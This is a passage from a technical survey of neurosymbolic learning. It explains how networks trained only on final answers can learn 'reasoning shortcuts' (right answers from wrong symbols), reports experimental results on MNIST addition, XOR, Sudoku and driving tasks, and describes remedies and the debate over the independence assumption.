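The comparison somewhat favours the E-PLL, because its network receives the coordinates of each pair of cells and Sudoku's rules all concern pairs. Rules that involve three or more cells may not fit this form. The loss also works only when the solver is the last component of the system. The method extends beyond puzzles. Trained on 17,000 natural proteins, it learned to choose amino acids for a given protein shape and matched the natural sequence at 48.4% of positions, against 45.1% with the ordinary pseudo-likelihood. On a set of small proteins it matched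 33.0%, against 17.9% for Rosetta, a widely used design program.

### Letting the solver correct the network

In visual Sudoku, Defresne and colleagues trained a digit network and the rules together. They write that the labels for the image cells were hidden, although they call the task "grounded" in the caption of the results table. The pseudo-likelihood needs complete grids, so training needs the solver again. For every training puzzle, an exact solver fills the image cells with the digits that minimise the cost function, given the labelled cells, the current rules and the network's current readings. The network and the rules then train on the completed grid.

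This is hard EM again, but it worked here, probably because of the finished cells. A puzzle with 17 images has 64 labelled cells, which usually leave few possible values for the images once the rules are roughly right, whereas a sum of two numbers can leave thousands of possibilities. Defresne and colleagues also started with 17-image puzzles and added those with more images later. This helps because the rules are close to random early in training, and the solver is slow then, so it is better to have few cells to fill.

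At test time, the digit network's scores also become costs, so the solver can weigh each reading against the learned rules and choose a different digit, as Mulamba and colleagues' solver did with hand-written rules.

The digit network read 98.8% of the images correctly. Over three runs, the system solved 69.3% to 72.9% of the puzzles when the solver could not correct the network's readings, and 92.1% to 93.4% when it could. The system that Li and colleagues built had a more accurate digit network, at 99.6% to 99.7%, and solved 90.7% to 93.1% of the same puzzles without corrections and 92.2% to 94.4% with them. The less accurate network made three to four times as many reading errors, but with corrections its system solved almost as many puzzles as Li and colleagues' system, and it trained in 3.2 hours compared with 4.7 for theirs.

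## Right answers from wrong symbols

When a network learns only from final answers, two ways of reading the images that lead to the same answers throughout the training data have the same loss, so training can't favour the right one, even with an exact gradient.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of symbol predictions that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true symbols. More training does not remove a shortcut, because its answers contain no error to correct.

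### Which readings fit the answers

Let α(a) be the symbol that the network reports when the true symbol is a. For example, a network that reads every 4 as a 9 has α(4) = 9. A reading fits if

S(α(z)) = S(z) for every set of symbols z in the training data

The correct reading, α(a) = a, always fits, and every other reading that fits is a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts this way, assuming that the images determine the symbols and the symbols determine the answer.

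MNIST addition has no shortcuts if one network reads each image separately and the training data include, for each digit, a pair of images that both show that digit. Two images of the digit a add up to 2a, so if the network reads a as α(a), it must satisfy α(a) + α(a) = 2a, which gives α(a) = a.

Shortcuts appear with fewer pairs. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives an example with only two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 gets both right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data removes the shortcut. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 determines the 5, then 4 + 5 = 9 and 5 + 3 = 8 determine the 4 and the 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 determines the 2.

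In other tasks, no amount of data can rule out the wrong symbols. Suppose each example is a pair of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is the XOR of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every label right, because swapping both digits never changes whether they differ.

Sudoku has many more shortcuts when grids are labeled only "valid" or "invalid". Renaming the digits consistently does not change whether a grid is valid, so all 9! = 362,880 ways to assign the nine names fit the labels, and only one is correct.

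Marra and colleagues describe an even weaker label. If the only training signal is that the digits in the first two images must add up to the digit in the third, the network can satisfy this constraint by classifying every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

The argument about pairs of equal digits extends to answers that depend on k images. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* presents a 2023 theorem for networks that read each image separately. If k copies of one symbol never give the same answer as k copies of another, the symbol error must go to zero as the answer error does. Suppose the network misreads a fraction e of the images of one digit as a particular other digit. It misreads all k images in a group of that digit this way with probability eᵏ, which always makes the answer wrong. The symbol error is therefore at most proportional to the k-th root of the answer error.

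This guarantee weakens quickly as k grows. With ten equally common digits, an answer error of 0.01% limits e to 10% for pairs of images, but doesn't limit it at all for groups of four. These are worst cases, since groups of mixed digits also reveal misreadings.

### Shortcuts from reading images together

A network that sees all the images at once has many more shortcuts, because it can output different symbols for the same digit depending on the digit next to it. For XOR, it can output either (0, 0) or (1, 1) for each of the two pairs with equal digits, and either (0, 1) or (1, 0) for each of the other two. This gives 2⁴ = 16 mappings that produce the correct XOR, and 15 of them are shortcuts. For addition, it can output the two digits in the wrong order and still get the right sum.

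Marconato and colleagues measured how often networks learn shortcuts, which give right answers from wrong symbols, using DeepProbLog, semantic loss and the fuzzy-logic system LTN. They trained 30 networks per method to near-perfect accuracy on data that contained every combination of symbols. On MNIST addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog networks learned a shortcut, as did 82.9% with semantic loss and 100% with LTN. None did when the networks had to process each digit separately. On the XOR of three bits, this requirement reduced the share of networks with shortcuts from 100% to zero. Swapping 0 and 1 is not a shortcut with three bits, because flipping an odd number of bits changes the XOR.

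The three methods compute different gradients, but when the network is certain of its symbols, the rules give the same answer under all three. A shortcut in which the network is certain therefore works for all of them, and changing how the gradient passes through the solver does not remove it.

A designer can look for shortcuts before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a set of tasks with shortcuts, and a tool called countrss. The tool writes the condition on α as a logical formula and counts its solutions with a model counter. For the rule "all three bits are 1", it finds 6 readings, one for each order of the bits. For the XOR of three bits it finds 24, because each of the 6 orders can be combined with any of the four ways to flip an even number of bits. With only one training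 example, the XOR count rises to 192. The tool needs a description of which symbol combinations the training data contain, and large tasks need an approximate counter.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the same question as a constraint problem. A solver can then check whether the intended reading is the only solution without counting the others.

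### When someone reuses the symbols

Suppose a self-driving car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and its network is trained on street photographs labelled "stop" or "go". A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light gets every label right, even if the photographs contain all combinations of lights and pedestrians.

Marconato and colleagues then imagine moving this network to an autonomous ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. The new rules are correct and the solver applies them correctly, but the network labels a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on.

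The shortcut also makes explanations wrong. When the network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, the solver's trace shows a red light as the reason the car stopped. The same mistake undermines formal verification, because a proof that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true doesn't cover pedestrians that the network classifies as something else.

Shortcuts do no harm if the rules and the kind of data never change and nobody uses the symbols for anything else. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes an agent that must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door. The agent can confuse the two objects and still learn the task perfectly. The confusion matters only when a new task requires one object but not the other.

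### Measured gaps between answers and symbols

Two groups of experiments compared the quality of answers and symbols. The scores below are F1 scores in percent, on test data like the training data:

| Task | Method | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odd addition (Marconato and colleagues) | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| | LTN | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Even-odd addition (Bortolotti and colleagues) | DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 |
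| | LTN | 66 | 5 |
| Coloured shapes | DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 |
| | LTN | 77 | 35 |
| Simulated driving | DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 |
| | LTN | 82 | 46 |

Even-odd addition is MNIST addition with only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The network can read even digits as odd and odd digits as even without changing any training sum. For example, 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 both equal 12. The networks in Marconato and colleagues' version processed each image separately and still learned the wrong digits. Their symbol scores were far below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing, which means they had learned a consistent but wrong reading.

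In the coloured-shapes task, each example consists of several pictures, each showing three shapes. The label records whether the pictures follow a common pattern, such as two shapes of the same colour in every picture. The rule treats colour and form alike, so the network can mix them up. The driving task uses computer-generated street scenes and has about 20 symbols and four possible actions.

Low symbol scores on the driving task come partly from shortcuts and partly from objects that are hard to recognise. Even when Bortolotti and colleagues trained a model with labels for nine of the symbols on about 700 images, it scored only 61% on symbols.

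They then tested the driving systems under the ambulance rules. DeepProbLog's score on actions fell from 80% to 62%, and LTN's from 82% to 72%. The score of a classifier built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, fell only from 90% to 81%, although the classifier has no rules to replace. This suggests that the new rules left many of the correct actions unchanged, so the test probably understates the damage a shortcut can do.

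### Adding rules, tasks and losses

A designer can remove a shortcut by adding a rule that the shortcut breaks. In the driving example, adding the rule that a light cannot be red and green at once excludes some wrong readings. A network that reports a red light for every pedestrian then breaks this rule whenever a pedestrian stands near a green light. In the addition example, the designer cannot do this, because the rule is already complete.

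Training one network on several tasks has a similar effect, since its symbols must fit all the answers at once. Marconato and colleagues trained on three pairs of digits, labelled with the sum, the product or both. Symbol scores were:

| Label | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Product | 37.6% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Both | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.3% |

The sum s and the product p determine two digits up to their order, because the digits are the solutions of t² − st + p = 0. Other training pairs must settle the order. The pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2) are not enough, even when both labels are available, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets the sum 9 and the product 20. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* wrongly states that these two pairs leave only the correct reading. Adding the pair (4, 3) excludes the swap.

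The second task has to be chosen carefully. With the same two pairs, a label that records whether the first digit is larger than the second excludes the earlier shortcut, but the network can still take another by reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6.

Other remedies change the loss. A reconstruction loss trains a second network to redraw each image from its symbol and some information about style. Two different digits then cannot share a symbol, because the symbol would not identify which one to draw. When a network sees both images at once, 16 readings fit XOR, and the reconstruction loss excludes 12 of them. It leaves every reading that only exchanges names, such as the swap of 0 and 1. It is also hard to apply to street photographs, where redrawing a pedestrian first requires separating the person from the background.

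An entropy loss rewards the network for using all symbols about equally often over a batch of images. This counters the tendency to use only a few symbols, but it doesn't determine which image belongs to which symbol.

Marconato and colleagues tried these losses on even-odd addition, along with labels for symbols. The table gives the symbol scores:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
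|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Symbol labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Symbol labels and entropy | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

Reconstruction did not improve the symbols and lowered LTN's score on the answers from 98.1% to 76.3%. Symbol labels barely helped DeepProbLog or LTN until Marconato and colleagues added the entropy loss. Semantic loss never got above 61.5% with any combination, probably because its separate output layer can predict the sum without relying on the symbols.

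The methods have the same shortcuts, but the remedies affect them differently, so how a system connects rules to the network still matters in practice. Takemura and Inoue (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, using a method that encodes rules and constraints together in one matrix.

### Labels and pretrained symbols

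Enough symbol labels can exclude every shortcut. A network that processes a whole scene at once may need labels for every combination of symbols, because it can read the labelled combinations correctly and misread the others. If the network processes each object separately, what it learns from one label carries over to other scenes.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a method that needs very few labels. The network converts each image to a list of numbers and averages the lists for a few labelled examples of each symbol to get that symbol's prototype. It assigns a new image to the symbol with the nearest prototype. The method substantially improved the symbols on rsbench tasks and on real driving photographs. Its theoretical guarantee requires the images of each symbol to form a separate cluster, which is plausible for digits but less so for a symbol such as "obstacle". According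 to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, the method does not remove all shortcuts on the driving photographs.

A pretrained model can supply symbols without human labels. It has seen red lights and pedestrians in many contexts, with captions that tell them apart, so it is less likely to confuse them. But a model with good features can still produce wrong symbols. In Bortolotti and colleagues' coloured-shapes task, the CLIP classifier scored 99% on the answers, while the symbols they extracted from it scored 32%. Noise from the extraction method may explain part of that gap. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* also cites 2025 studies in which vision-language models misidentified some basic visual properties, and one in which language models invented symbols for a task, gave them wrong values and still got high accuracy.

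People sometimes train without symbol labels, then use a few labelled images to rename the symbols. This works if the network has only swapped names, as when it reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Renaming can't separate digits that the network reads as the same symbol.

Systems that learn the rules as well as the symbols have even more shortcuts, because wrong rules can compensate for wrong symbols. Swapping symbol names does less harm here, since the learned rules change to match. Other shortcuts produce the right answer on every training example but fail on new combinations of familiar symbols. Symbol labels also help less, since a network can read the symbols correctly and still learn the wrong rules.

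### Reporting that the symbols are uncertain

When some shortcuts cannot be ruled out, a system could at least indicate which symbols are uncertain. For two images with an XOR of 1, it should assign probability 0.5 to (0, 1) and 0.5 to (1, 0). A network that predicts the two digits independently cannot do this.

Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second digits are 1. The condition requires p(1 − q) = 0.5 and (1 − p)q = 0.5. Subtracting the equations gives p = q, so p(1 − p) would have to be 0.5, but its maximum is 0.25. The closest values, p = q = 0.5, give each of the four pairs probability 0.25 and produce the correct label only half the time.

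Training moves the network away from this point. The probability of the right answer is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, and its derivative with respect to p is 1 − 2q. If q starts slightly below 0.5, the gradient raises p, and a p above 0.5 then lowers q, until the network is certain of (1, 0). If q starts slightly above 0.5, training leads to (0, 1) instead.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained 20 such networks on XOR with MNIST images. All 20 learned to predict the label, and 11 of them had swapped 0 and 1. The networks were just as confident when they were wrong. van Krieken and colleagues prove that, except in extremely rare cases, a network with independent predictions cannot represent uncertainty between shortcuts.

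They also trained a network that processes both images together and outputs one probability for each of the four pairs. It learned to give 0.5 to each of the two pairs that fit the label. This required a special loss that rewards equal probabilities for all the pairs that fit, because the usual loss also pushes such networks towards certainty. The special loss suits XOR, where the data cannot show which pair is correct. In MNIST addition, it would train the network to spread its probability over all ten pairs that add up to 9, even though examples with other sums make it possible to identify the digits.

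### The dispute over independence

van Krieken and colleagues had already criticised independent predictions in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024). They argued that the assumption gives the loss several separate minima and favours overconfident solutions. In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Faronius and Dos Martires replied that the 2024 analysis used a non-standard semantic loss that left out negative examples. In their own experiments, independence helped learning. It avoided a winner-take-all effect, in which one of the allowed combinations takes all the probability. van Krieken and colleagues answered that these experiments used a problem without shortcuts.

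Both results can hold. If the answers determine the symbols, the correct solution assigns symbols to each image with certainty, and independent predictions can represent that. The limitation appears when the answers allow shortcuts, or when the image itself does not determine the symbols, for example because a truck blocks part of the view.

Marra and colleagues add that independence is a modelling choice. In DeepProbLog, for example, a programmer can add a hidden coin that chooses between two digit networks. If one network reads XOR digits correctly and the other swaps 0 and 1, a fair coin gives each reading a probability of one half, which independent predictions cannot do. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this but point out that the usual benchmarks use fixed programs without such a coin.

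An ensemble does the same without changing the program. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes bears, a 2024 method that trains several networks on the same answers and rewards them for predicting different symbols. Their averaged prediction for a symbol stays certain if every network agrees on it. In the driving example, the networks would agree on green lights and disagree on pedestrians and red lights. Five to ten networks were enough in the experiments. The ensemble doesn't correct the symbols, but a person can label the uncertain ones first. This took fewer labels than choosing symbols by a single network's uncertainty.

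van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, use a single network that predicts the symbols in several steps. All symbols start out hidden. At each step, the network predicts the hidden symbols independently and reveals some of them, and later predictions depend on the revealed ones. For an XOR of 1, it could reveal the first digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose the opposite digit for the second. Each step uses independent predictions, so the usual methods for computing the probability of an answer still apply.

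The training loss has three parts. One trains the network to restore hidden symbols, one trains it to predict the answer, and one rewards it for covering all the symbols that fit the answer. The first part takes its symbols from the network's own guesses, keeping only those that produce the right answer. Finding such guesses is NP-hard in general, so large problems need approximations. The method had the best accuracy among neurosymbolic systems on visual path planning and on tasks from rsbench, and it matched or improved on the calibration of bears. The method still can't determine which of two equally good readings is correct.

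### Compared with a pipeline

A pipeline avoids the problem by training the perception network on labelled symbols. Marconato and colleagues compared the two approaches on BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam photographs with 21 symbols and four possible actions. In the pipeline, they trained the network on the symbol labels, froze it, and used DeepProbLog only to derive the actions. The F1 scores were:

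| Training | Actions | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| With entropy loss | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| With symbol labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| With symbol labels and entropy loss | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Pipeline, symbol labels only | 64.8% | 60.3% |

Training on action labels alone gave better action predictions than the pipeline but much worse symbol predictions. With both kinds of labels, the symbol predictions were as good as the pipeline's and the action predictions were 3.4 points better, so the gradient from the action labels was still useful. Adding symbol labels lowered the action score by about three points compared with training on actions alone, partly because the annotations were poor. Many photographs in which a left turn was possible had labels that marked the necessary symbols as absent, and every version of DeepProbLog trained with symbol labels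 learned this error.

A pipeline needs symbol labels anyway, so a designer can set some aside to test the symbols. A system trained only on answers has no such labels, and its accuracy on the answers can't reveal a shortcut. Comparing the symbols that several trained networks produce is a partial check. If the networks all answer correctly but disagree on the symbols, at least one has learned the wrong symbols. If they agree, they may all have learned the same shortcut.
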